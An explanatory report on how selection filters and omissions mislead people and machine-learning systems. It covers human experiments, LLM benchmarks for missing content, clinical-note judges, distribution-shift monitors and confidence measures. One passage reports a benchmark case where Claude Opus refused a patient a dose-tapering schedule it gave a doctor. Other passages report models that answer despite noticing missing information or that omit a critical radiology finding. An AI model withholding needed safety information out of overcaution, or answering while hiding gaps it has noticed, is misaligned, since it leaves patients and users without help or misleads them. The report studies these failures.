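The participants may have forgotten about the hidden draws, or remembered them but been unable to correct for them. Enke found that most could do the necessary calculation. When asked for the average of ten draws that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% gave the right answer.

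In another version of the experiment, the source chose which draws to show at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants saw four of eight draws and had to estimate the average of all eight. Each hidden draw was 100 on average, so if the visible draws averaged 125, the best estimate was 112.5. People who had the hidden draws in mind but found selection confusing should have done well here. Instead, neglect was about as common as before, and many participants again averaged only the draws they could see.

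Enke then made the visible numbers harder to add up without making the hidden ones harder to infer. In the simple version, half the numbers in the pool were 70 and half were 130. The complex version replaced the 130s with 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. In both versions, anyone who had guessed "above 100" could be certain that every hidden draw was a 70. Neglect was still 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex version, although people spent longer on it. The harder arithmetic seems to have drawn attention away from the missing numbers.

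A reminder to pay attention to the draws that the source didn't show reduced median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10 and mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Forgetting therefore explains much of the error but not all of it, since some people still made it with the reminder on their screen. Seeing other people's answers had less effect. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants rarely revised their estimates after seeing those of two others.

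The reminder worked because Enke knew some draws were hidden and the participants knew the rule for hiding them. Outside the laboratory, someone has to discover the filter before reminding anyone about it.

### Channelled attention

People can also miss evidence because they believe they don't need it. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) argue in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* that a person's theory of the world determines which data they pay attention to, and that a false theory can lead them to ignore the data that would refute it.

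Their main example is a patient deciding whether to buy a cold medicine. A quick recovery is worth $10 to the patient and the medicine costs $2, so the medicine is worth buying only if it raises the chance of a quick recovery by more than 20 percentage points. In fact, 60% of colds clear up quickly with or without it. But the patient is certain that only 30% clear up quickly without it, and is unsure how many do with it.

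The patient therefore keeps track of the colds they treat and learns, correctly, that 60% of them clear up quickly. They conclude that the medicine adds 30 percentage points, which is worth $3, and go on paying $2 for it. Unlike the lender, this patient could get the missing evidence, by watching a friend who leaves colds untreated. The patient would expect about 30 quick recoveries among 100 such colds, and there would be about 60, a result roughly 200 million times as likely if the true rate is 60% as if it is 30%. But the patient sees no point in counting, because they think they already know the answer.

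Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues define when such an error lasts. Let n be everything the person has noticed so far, π their theory and λ an alternative, usually the truth. The test is the ratio

P(n | π) / P(n | λ)

The theory is *attentionally unstable* if this ratio has some chance of approaching zero as evidence accumulates, meaning that what the person notices becomes far more likely under the alternative than under the theory. Otherwise it is *attentionally stable*. The definition assumes that the person ignores only information that is useless according to their theory.

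If the patient notices only treated colds, the theory is stable. Suppose the patient initially gave the true figure for treated colds a 10% chance and spread the rest over other figures. Experience rules out the other figures, and the ratio settles at about 0.1. If the patient also counted untreated colds, the ratio would fall towards zero.

A person can still discover an error through *incidental learning*, when data they track for some other purpose contradict their theory. If the patient had been less sure about untreated colds, they would have counted those too and discovered the mistake. Someone who believes in a miracle cure for baldness will eventually notice that they are still buying the cure instead of shampoo, but a believer in a cold remedy won't notice a mistake this way because colds always go away. Similarly, a shop owner who tracks profits will find out if they have misjudged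 sales at the price they charge, but not at other prices.

People are generally more likely to discover that they have been tracking something irrelevant than that they have been ignoring something relevant. Someone who tracks an irrelevant factor collects the data that show it makes no difference. Someone who wrongly believes that nothing has been filtered is ignoring something relevant, and has no reason to count what didn't arrive.

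The framework is theoretical and makes extreme assumptions. The patient gives no chance to the true recovery rate for untreated colds and ignores everything that their theory treats as useless. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that real people would notice a mushroom cloud whatever theory they held. But people can miss surprisingly large things. In one experiment, many viewers counting basketball passes didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

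### Why a false model can beat a true one

In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba proves that a false theory can survive even when its holder compares it directly with the truth and has infinite data. Whether it survives depends on how accurately it predicts outcomes once behaviour has settled, and on how tightly the holder's prior beliefs concentrate around that settled state. A simple false theory held with firm beliefs can be harder to dislodge than a complex true one.

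The lender example shows how both conditions can matter. The lender's false model puts the default rate at exactly 5% for people with regular incomes and 40% for the rest. A rival model includes the true rates but initially gives every default rate equal probability. The lender makes 100 loans, all to people with regular incomes, and five borrowers default. The false model gave this result a probability of 18%, while the rival gave it only 1%, because its prior made every number of defaults from zero to 100 equally likely.

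The comparison thus favours the false model by 18 to one, and after 10,000 loans with 500 defaults the figure would be about 180 to one. The false model is right about the loans the lender makes, and in this Berk-Nash equilibrium the lender never makes the loans that the rival model would predict better.

### Finding missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models notice an omission when their input contains the evidence for it. The researchers gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing, a task that a short program could do perfectly. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code.

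The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model finds with the share of its listed lines that really are missing. A model therefore can't do well by listing the whole document. These are the two best averages, one from the middle and the lowest, in per cent:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
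| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The pattern of errors is more informative. Three of the models were far better at finding inserted lines than missing ones, scoring about 99.5% on poems with insertions. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because scattered gaps kept interrupting them as they reproduced the text.

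Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input to produce each new word. A model can attend to an inserted line because it occupies a position in the text, but a deleted line leaves no position to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

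### Omissions in clinical notes

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Three audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Because people can't check every note, companies often have a second language model, called a judge, compare the note with a transcript of the consultation. The transcript serves as a reference sample because it contains what the note left out.

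*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had a sound note and a copy with one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Omissions were even harder to detect when the judge was given one note at a time, as it would be in practice, without a sound copy for comparison. The version that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

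Telling the judge to check for missing information, which resembles Enke's reminder, made it flag more notes but hardly improved its accuracy. In one comparison, it flagged 42.3% of notes with omissions, up from 9.6%, but also 32.1% of sound notes, up from 7.4%. Enke's participants could infer the missing numbers as soon as they thought of them, but the judge still had to work out which of dozens of facts in a long conversation the note had left out.

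Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces one open question, whether anything is missing, with many narrow ones, such as whether the note records the patient's penicillin allergy. Fox and colleagues built one system that listed and checked the facts in separate steps. An automated search for better prompts produced a second system, which was instructed to do much the same thing in a single step. The first system caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. The second, which could also reason at length, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

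Both methods missed most omissions. They did especially badly when the note mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere, because the fact was then only partly missing. In ten cases where the first system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician who didn't know which was which sided with the first system every time. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten cases is a small sample.

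### How much does attention explain?

The attention explanation fits several of these results. Models find insertions more easily than deletions, the clinical judges from two model families showed the same imbalance, and markers help. But a marker also reveals where each gap is and how many there are, which would make the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty. Even with markers, GPT-4.1-mini scored only about 52%.

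The explanation also can't be a fixed limit on what such models can do, since models with the same basic design averaged anywhere from 15% to 71%. A model taking the AbsenceBench test does have something to attend to, because each missing line still appears in the original document. The model can look for each of the original's lines in the copy, one at a time. Reasoning models may have done something like this. They typically wrote several times as much text as the document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspect that they were reconstructing the document.

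Fox and colleagues provide a more direct test. They gave a judge different kinds of help on the same 131 omissions:

| Help given to the judge | Paired score on omissions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.570 |
| A list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 |
| Room to reason at length | 0.670 |
| Both the list and room to reason | 0.699 |
| A list of facts and a separate verdict on each | 0.786 |

The list put every missing fact in the prompt but produced only about a third of the improvement. Most of the rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact instead of one score for the whole note. The exact shares are uncertain, because the two scores for a judge with the list and a single overall verdict each come from one run, and scores varied between runs. Still, the problem seems to be more than an omission giving the model nothing to attend to, and the form of the question seems to matter at least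 as much as what the model can attend to.

Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and of the other errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people don't find omissions much harder to catch than mistakes in the text.

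### Leaving out what is in plain sight

Attention to gaps can't explain why a model leaves out something that is present in its input. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases, each with a lump in the lung and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked four models to report all significant findings, they almost always mentioned the second one. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, they often left it out:

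| Model | Share of cases in which it reported the second finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

None of the models ever mentioned the other danger when told to report only the lump, but that may show only that they followed the instruction. The results in the table are more worrying, because a doctor could easily ask for a work-up of a lump without meaning to exclude an emergency.

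Shin compares this with the gorilla experiment and with a later one in which 83% of radiologists looking for lumps missed a gorilla in a chest scan. In both people and models, the task determined what counted as relevant, much as the patient's theory did in the cold-medicine example. But the experiment on models measured only what they reported, so it can't show whether they processed the second finding and left it out or barely processed it. A second model given an open-ended instruction recovered every omitted finding in a test of 24 cases.

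Sometimes a model clearly has the information and withholds it. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented the same medical problems as questions from a patient and from a doctor. In one case, a patient had ten days of an anxiety drug left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave the doctor one all five times. The two versions also differed in wording and in some details, so the doctor's credentials may not be the only reason for the difference. The scenarios involved conflicts between caution and helpfulness, so they don't show how often models withhold information in ordinary conversations.

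*IatroBench* also shows how a test can make a judge seem unable to notice omissions when it can. A detailed evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 answers, but a simpler judge model found no such harm in 477 of them. When two physicians used the judge's scoring rules, however, they agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other. The rules gave little weight to withheld information if the answer referred the patient to someone who could help. Gringras therefore blames the rules, and a better judge that followed them would still rate the same omissions as harmless.

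A model may also notice a gap without acting on it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) discusses people who ask a model for legal help without knowing which facts matter. It cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, in which models silently assumed the missing facts and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. It also cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them an average of 24% worse at declining to answer.

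According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a model may recognise in its reasoning that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. Further training made two open models better at recognising such questions and at declining to answer them, but they still recognised more than they declined. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model failed to notice the missing information or noticed and answered anyway.

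## Comparing new inputs with the training data

When a filter starts after a system has finished learning, the system can use its training data as a reference sample. It only has to check whether the new inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't need a formula for the population.

### Comparing two batches

Suppose that a review site starts hiding some bad reviews in June. A reader has 100 reviews from the spring, 25 of them bad, and 100 from June, 12 of them bad. A *two-sample test* estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the general procedure, which works like this for the reviews:

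1. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5%.
2. Reduce the difference between the samples to one number. Here it is the gap between the two shares of bad reviews, which is 13 percentage points.
3. Work out how often a gap at least this large would appear if nothing had changed. One way is to shuffle all 200 reviews, deal them into two groups of 100 and record the gap, then repeat this thousands of times.
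4. Raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap that large. In this case about 3% do, so the test raises an alarm.

Shuffling works because two samples from the same distribution are interchangeable, as *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (2024) explains. If the distribution hasn't changed, the real split between training data and new inputs should look much like a random one.

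Photographs and documents are harder to compare, because there is no obvious single share to look at. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They label the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1, mix them, set some aside, and train on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so it should get about half of the held-out inputs right. With 1,000 held-out inputs, its accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time.

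The classifier's most confident answers also show what has changed. If a filter has started to remove something, the inputs that the classifier most confidently calls old resemble the missing cases.

Another approach is to compress the inputs before comparing them. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried several ways of doing this on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They altered the new images in several ways, one of which was a filter that removed some or all of the images in one class. The best method overall was to run a two-sample test on the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images, which meant comparing ten probabilities per image instead of hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

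Compression can hide a shift. Because many different images produce the same output, the mix of images could change while the mix of outputs stayed the same. Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is very unlikely unless an adversary arranges it.

An alarm doesn't show whether the change matters, because data shift constantly and many shifts do little harm to a system's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest finding the inputs that look most typical of the new data, getting correct labels for them, and checking the system's answers against those labels. This makes sensible use of a small labelling budget, but the labels have to come from outside the system.

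### Detecting a single unusual input

Some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to assess each input as it arrives instead of collecting a batch first. *Out-of-distribution detection* gives each input a score for how unusual it is and flags any input whose score passes a threshold. The score usually comes from a classifier trained on the familiar data. Output-based methods treat the classifier's low confidence as a sign that an input is unusual. Feature-based methods use the classifier's *features*, the internal numbers it computes just before choosing a label, and measure how far they are from those of the training examples.

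Neither kind of method can detect a filter that starts after training and only removes cases, because every input that still arrives is of a familiar kind. If a site hides its one-star reviews, each remaining four-star review looks normal, and only the mix of reviews has changed. Single-input detection is more useful when someone lifts a filter that was in place during training, because unfamiliar kinds of cases then start to arrive.

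*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the popular methods are unreliable even for detecting whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data. These methods instead measure whether the input produces unusual features or an uncertain label.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. A network can tell a cat from a truck without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, and the features this one computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Given one image of a dog and one from a familiar category, a feature-based method rated the dog as more unusual only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

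A classifier's confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs and low on familiar ones. When a small network trained on cars and trucks was shown dogs, it labelled them as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. *CORE* (2026) notes that output-based methods miss any unfamiliar input that the classifier labels confidently. Networks were also often uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, since more than one label could be right.

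Li and colleagues also tested 14 image models, using the large photograph collection ImageNet as the familiar data. They set each model's confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many images from three other collections also passed. On average, 66.5% of those images passed. The largest model let through fewer, but still 45% to 56%, depending on the collection.

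Detection worked less well in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, the detector passed about 95% of examples based on image captions, roughly the same share as for familiar examples, and 83% to 88% of examples based on questions about Wikipedia articles.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

Li and colleagues tried several popular remedies, and each had a problem of its own:

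- **Measuring uncertainty about the model itself.** This uncertainty shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows, so detection got worse with more training data.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice.
- **Training the model to be uncertain about foreign examples.** This improved the detection of most new classes. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the model should have been able to label.
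- **Estimating how common each input is.** If the training data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only ten of cat, each dog breed is rare. A model that counts breeds would rate every dog as about 100 times more unusual than any cat.

The last remedy comes closest to addressing the right question, but it is incomplete. Whether an input probably came from elsewhere depends on how common it is both in the familiar data and elsewhere. A detector trained only on familiar data has no information about how common it is elsewhere.

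The 66.5% figure depends on the threshold and on the three collections, one of which the researchers consider especially challenging. Larger models trained on more varied data also do better. The basic argument holds regardless, but it applies less to batch tests. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can learn what separates dogs from cats, because its training data includes the dogs. Even a test on the original network's outputs might detect the dogs, since the share of images labelled "cat" would rise.

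### Why unlabelled inputs don't reveal accuracy

After a system detects a shift, the next question is usually how accurate it still is. Suppose that 30% of the new inputs are of kinds for which it has no labelled data, and that it is 95% accurate on the rest. The familiar inputs contribute 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5 percentage points, to its overall accuracy. The unfamiliar ones contribute between 0 and 30 points, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. Collecting more unlabelled inputs would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

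*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose a learner knows the exact distributions of the labelled training data and the new inputs. It can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if its assumptions about the shift also determine how the new labels depend on the inputs. In general, then, determining a classifier's accuracy on new data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that data.

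A system's accuracy on new inputs can be unclear even if every input is of a familiar kind. Suppose a clinic's software predicts that a patient is ill if they have a cough. In its training data, half the patients were ill, and 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones had a cough. The share of patients with a cough then falls from 60% to 42%. One possible cause is a telephone service that now sends about half of coughing patients elsewhere. Another is a new specialist clinic that takes three quarters of the ill patients, whether or not they cough.

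| | Training data | Filter depends on cough | Filter depends on illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a cough | 60% | 42% | 42% |
| Share of coughing patients who are ill | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| Share of other patients who are ill | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Accuracy of the software | 80% | 82% | 74% |

The first filter produces covariate shift and the second produces label shift. The software receives the same mix of inputs either way, but its accuracy rises slightly in one case and falls in the other. An analyst who knew which filter was operating could calculate the correct accuracy from the old labels. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under both kinds of shift.

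Estimates can still be useful. Garg and colleagues also developed a method based on confidence scores that was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods in their tests, although their proof implies that it must fail on some shifts. Knowing what caused a shift can help too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how a system produces its model's features. Once an engineer has observed these changes, the method applies them to labelled reference data to estimate the model's current performance.

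### Guarantees for each class

A system can express uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. For instance, a medical classifier might return "flu or pneumonia", with the aim that its sets include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. That average can hide repeated failures on a rare disease, so a stricter aim is 90% for each disease.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that old labels and unlimited new inputs are not generally enough to achieve this efficiently. Suppose half of a hospital's new patients are young and half are old. In one possible world, only young patients get pneumonia, and the classifier recognises it easily in them. In another, old patients get it too, but with symptoms that the classifier doesn't associate with pneumonia. The patients' recorded symptoms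 are the same in both worlds, and only the true diagnoses differ.

To be safe in the second world, the system has to include pneumonia in its answers for many old patients. In the first world, including it is unnecessary and makes those answers less useful. A system could always meet the 90% target by listing every disease, but the doctor would learn nothing from that list.

New labels solve the problem, and the number needed can be calculated in advance. With ten diseases, a 90% target for each and 95% confidence that all ten targets hold, the paper's method needs at least 57 labelled patients per disease before it can safely leave any disease off a list. The number of labels needed for precise thresholds grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels. The proof assumes that the relation between inputs and diagnoses can change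 in any way. The learner may not need new labels if the shift is known to be purely a covariate or label shift.

### Algorithms that may refuse

An algorithm can promise more if it is allowed to refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define an algorithm that receives labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs. It either refuses or returns a classifier, and with high probability it must meet two requirements:

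- If it returns a classifier, that classifier has a low error rate on the new inputs.
- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it doesn't refuse.

Without the second requirement, an algorithm could meet the first by always refusing.

Suppose a lender knows that applicants repay if their credit score is above some cut-off. In its training data, everyone who scored 49 or less defaulted and everyone who scored 51 or more repaid, so any cut-off between 49 and 51 fits. If only 1% of new applicants score between 49 and 51, each of these cut-offs is wrong about at most 1% of new applicants, so the algorithm can safely accept the new data. This is true even if all the other new applicants score above 90 and hardly anyone in the training data did. If 20% of new applicants score between 49 and 51, the algorithm refuses the new data.

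With many features, the candidate rules can be much harder to narrow down. Another of the paper's methods, much like the test for low-degree truncation, compares averages of products of features in the training inputs and the new inputs. If the averages differ too much, the method gives no answer. Otherwise, it fits a simple formula to the training data.

These methods need no assumptions about the distribution of the new inputs, but the training inputs must follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one, and the rule to be learned must be simple, such as a flat boundary or a small decision tree. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to some neural networks. This extension requires that the training inputs have few extreme values and that the labels not be too extreme in either the training or the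 new data.

Conditions like these are hard to avoid. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show that without assumptions about the training inputs, the task is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for a flat boundary. They also show how to turn an algorithm that refuses whole batches into one that refuses individual inputs. When the original algorithm refuses a batch, it has in effect found a difference between the training inputs and the new ones. The converted algorithm uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions, and refuses any input in a region that contains almost no training data. Unlike the detectors that Li and colleagues criticised, it can use a whole batch of new inputs to decide what counts as foreign.

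The most important assumption is that the same rule gives the correct labels for the training data and the new data. If the true cut-off for new applicants has risen from 50 to 70, the algorithm can't detect this from their scores. It will accept everyone who scores between 50 and 70 and classify them wrongly. A more general version of the guarantee allows for such changes by adding a term, λ, to the permitted error. This term is the lowest total error that any single rule of the assumed kind can achieve on the training data and the new data. If no rule works well on both, λ is large and the guarantee is very weak.

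Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the guarantee by removing another term, the best error achievable on the training data. But λ remains, and it generally can't be estimated without labels for the new inputs, so an algorithm that accepts can't compute how much error its guarantee permits.

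### Monitoring disagreement between models

Another way to look for problems without labels is to compare several models. Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. If they label a new input differently, the training data probably don't determine its label, and at least one of the models must be wrong.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced a method of this kind called Detectron. As *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains, Detectron trains a second model to disagree with the first on the new inputs and raises an alarm if the two disagree much more than they would on familiar inputs. The original experiments controlled false alarms by running Detectron 100 times on random sets of familiar inputs for each sample size.

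Detectron needs the training data and further training each time it checks a new batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a cheaper method called D3M, which has three steps:

1. Train a network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of just one. Their average prediction serves as the main model's answer.
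2. Take a batch of familiar inputs that the network didn't train on, draw many versions of the model's predictions from this range, and count how often each disagrees with the main model. Record the highest rate of disagreement. Repeat this for many batches to learn what is normal.
3. Do the same for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if its highest rate is among the top 10% of those recorded earlier.

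If nothing has changed, this raises a false alarm about 10% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newer version of a standard set of small photographs, and tissue images from different hospitals. The table gives the share of batches in which each method detected the shift when allowed a 10% false-alarm rate. The last column gives results for the old-versus-new classifier test.

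| Data | Inputs in batch | D3M | Detectron | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 25% | 57% | 51% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| Photographs | 20 | 45% | 54% | 4% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% |
| Tissue images | 20 | 93% | 100% | 59% |
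| Tissue images | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% |

On the photographs, where the shift was subtle, disagreement was much more informative than the classifier test. But the classifier test did best on the largest batches of heart-disease records. D3M's results on those records also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. D3M needs careful tuning because one of its settings can make it raise an alarm every time, which produces a perfect detection rate.

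D3M also monitored a model that used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. The model's accuracy barely changed when it was trained on data from before 2018 and tested on later periods, and D3M raised few alarms. When the model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and older patients were added to the test data, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the true relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If the relation changes but the inputs don't, the models will keep agreeing even though they are wrong. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the method also fails, however many inputs it receives, if the plausible models already disagree at least as much on familiar inputs as on new ones. A harmful shift then triggers the alarm about as rarely as no shift does. A more accurate main model makes this failure less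 likely.

D3M is designed to ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy, so it is poorly suited to detecting filters. Suppose a hospital starts sending its most difficult cases elsewhere. The remaining patients are easier to diagnose, so the models agree more and D3M raises no alarm. That is the right response if the only aim is to diagnose the patients who arrive, but anyone using the records to estimate how common serious illness is in the area will get the wrong answer. The classifier test could detect this change because it looks for any difference between the old and new patients.

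### When the training data passed through the same filter

All of these methods miss a filter that the training data also passed through. If a reader learned from filtered restaurant reviews and the same filter is still operating, new reviews will have the same mix, and a two-sample test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm only 5% of the time.

A testable learning algorithm must by definition accept when the old and new inputs have the same distribution, as they do here. Its guarantee doesn't cover the diners who never write a review. D3M doesn't help either, since it learns what level of disagreement is normal from data that came through the same filter.

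### When the filter tightens slowly

A system that keeps retraining can also miss a filter that started after its initial training. Suppose a site hides slightly more bad reviews each month, so that their share falls steadily from 25% to 5% over 50 months. If the system retrains each month on the latest reviews and compares the next month's reviews with them, each comparison covers a drop of only 0.4 percentage points.

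The best way to tell old reviews from new ones is to call the bad ones old and the rest new. From one month to the next, this rule is right 50.2% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for how often their test detects a difference of a given size. By their formula, a test with 1,000 held-out reviews and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm in about 6% of months. Over 50 months, that is about three alarms, compared with two or three if nothing had changed. Detecting a single month's change 80% of the time would take nearly 390,000 held-out reviews.

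Comparing the first month with the last is much easier. The same rule is right 60% of the time, and a test with 1,000 held-out reviews would almost always detect the difference. The system therefore needs to keep some of its earliest data as a fixed reference. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible, because keeping sensitive training data may breach privacy rules.

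## What a model's confidence does and does not measure

A monitor that compares batches of inputs needs many cases and some stored training data. Someone who asks a language model a single question has neither, and usually has to rely on the model's "confidence", which can mean any of three numbers.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Suppose someone asks a language model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. An engineer can combine the probabilities of the tokens it wrote into a single *output probability*. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses the average:

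c = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 80%. Multiplying them gives about 50%, the probability of that exact wording. Either way, the number describes how readily the network produces these words.

*Agreement* is how often the model gives the same answer when someone asks the question repeatedly and the wording of the answers varies at random. If six of ten answers name KRAS G12C and four name a different mutant, KRAS G12D, agreement is 60%. All ten answers come from the same output probabilities, so asking again adds no information about the drug.

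*Stated confidence* is the percentage a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Researchers are still working out how models compute this number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the simplest account, in which the model reads off the probabilities of its answer's tokens. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that models appear to form the number while they answer, store it, and retrieve it when asked. The stored values help explain the stated number even after accounting for token probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that stated confidence largely imitates how people express confidence in the training text.

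A model's output probabilities, the agreement among its sampled answers, and its stated confidence are all calculated without the cases that a filter removed. Training fits the probabilities to the text that passed the filter, the answers are sampled from those probabilities, and the same network produces the stated confidence.

### Calibration on filtered data

Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer, and on data like its training data 90% of its answers are right. After deployment, 20% of its cases are of a kind that the filter withheld. The model gets only half of these right but remains 90% confident. Its accuracy is

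0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

while its stated confidence stays at 90%. In 1,000 cases, a user who trusts that figure expects 100 errors and gets 180. More than half of them come from the 200 cases of the withheld kind.

The example assumes that confidence doesn't fall on unfamiliar cases. If it fell to 50% on the withheld kind of case, average confidence would also be 82%, and the user could see which answers to doubt. Confidence does sometimes fall this way, which is why some methods of out-of-distribution detection rely on it. But nothing in training required it to fall on cases that were left out.

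Engineers often correct a model's confidence by comparing it with the model's accuracy on labelled test data. If the test data came through the same filter, the model's 90% confidence will match its accuracy, and they will leave it unchanged. If they had labels for the deployed cases, they could lower every figure to 82%. This would make the average correct, but 82% would be too low for familiar cases and far too high for the withheld kind.

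### Semantic entropy

A model can be sure of an answer's meaning but unsure how to phrase it. "Paris" and "It's Paris" share the probability between them, so neither looks very likely. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring agreement between meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
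2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model decides.
3. Find the share of answers in each group, P(c), and calculate the *semantic entropy*, which is −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

For the six-to-four split on sotorasib, this is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.67 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are all right or all wrong. (This is the simpler version of the method. The full version also uses the probabilities of the answers' tokens.)

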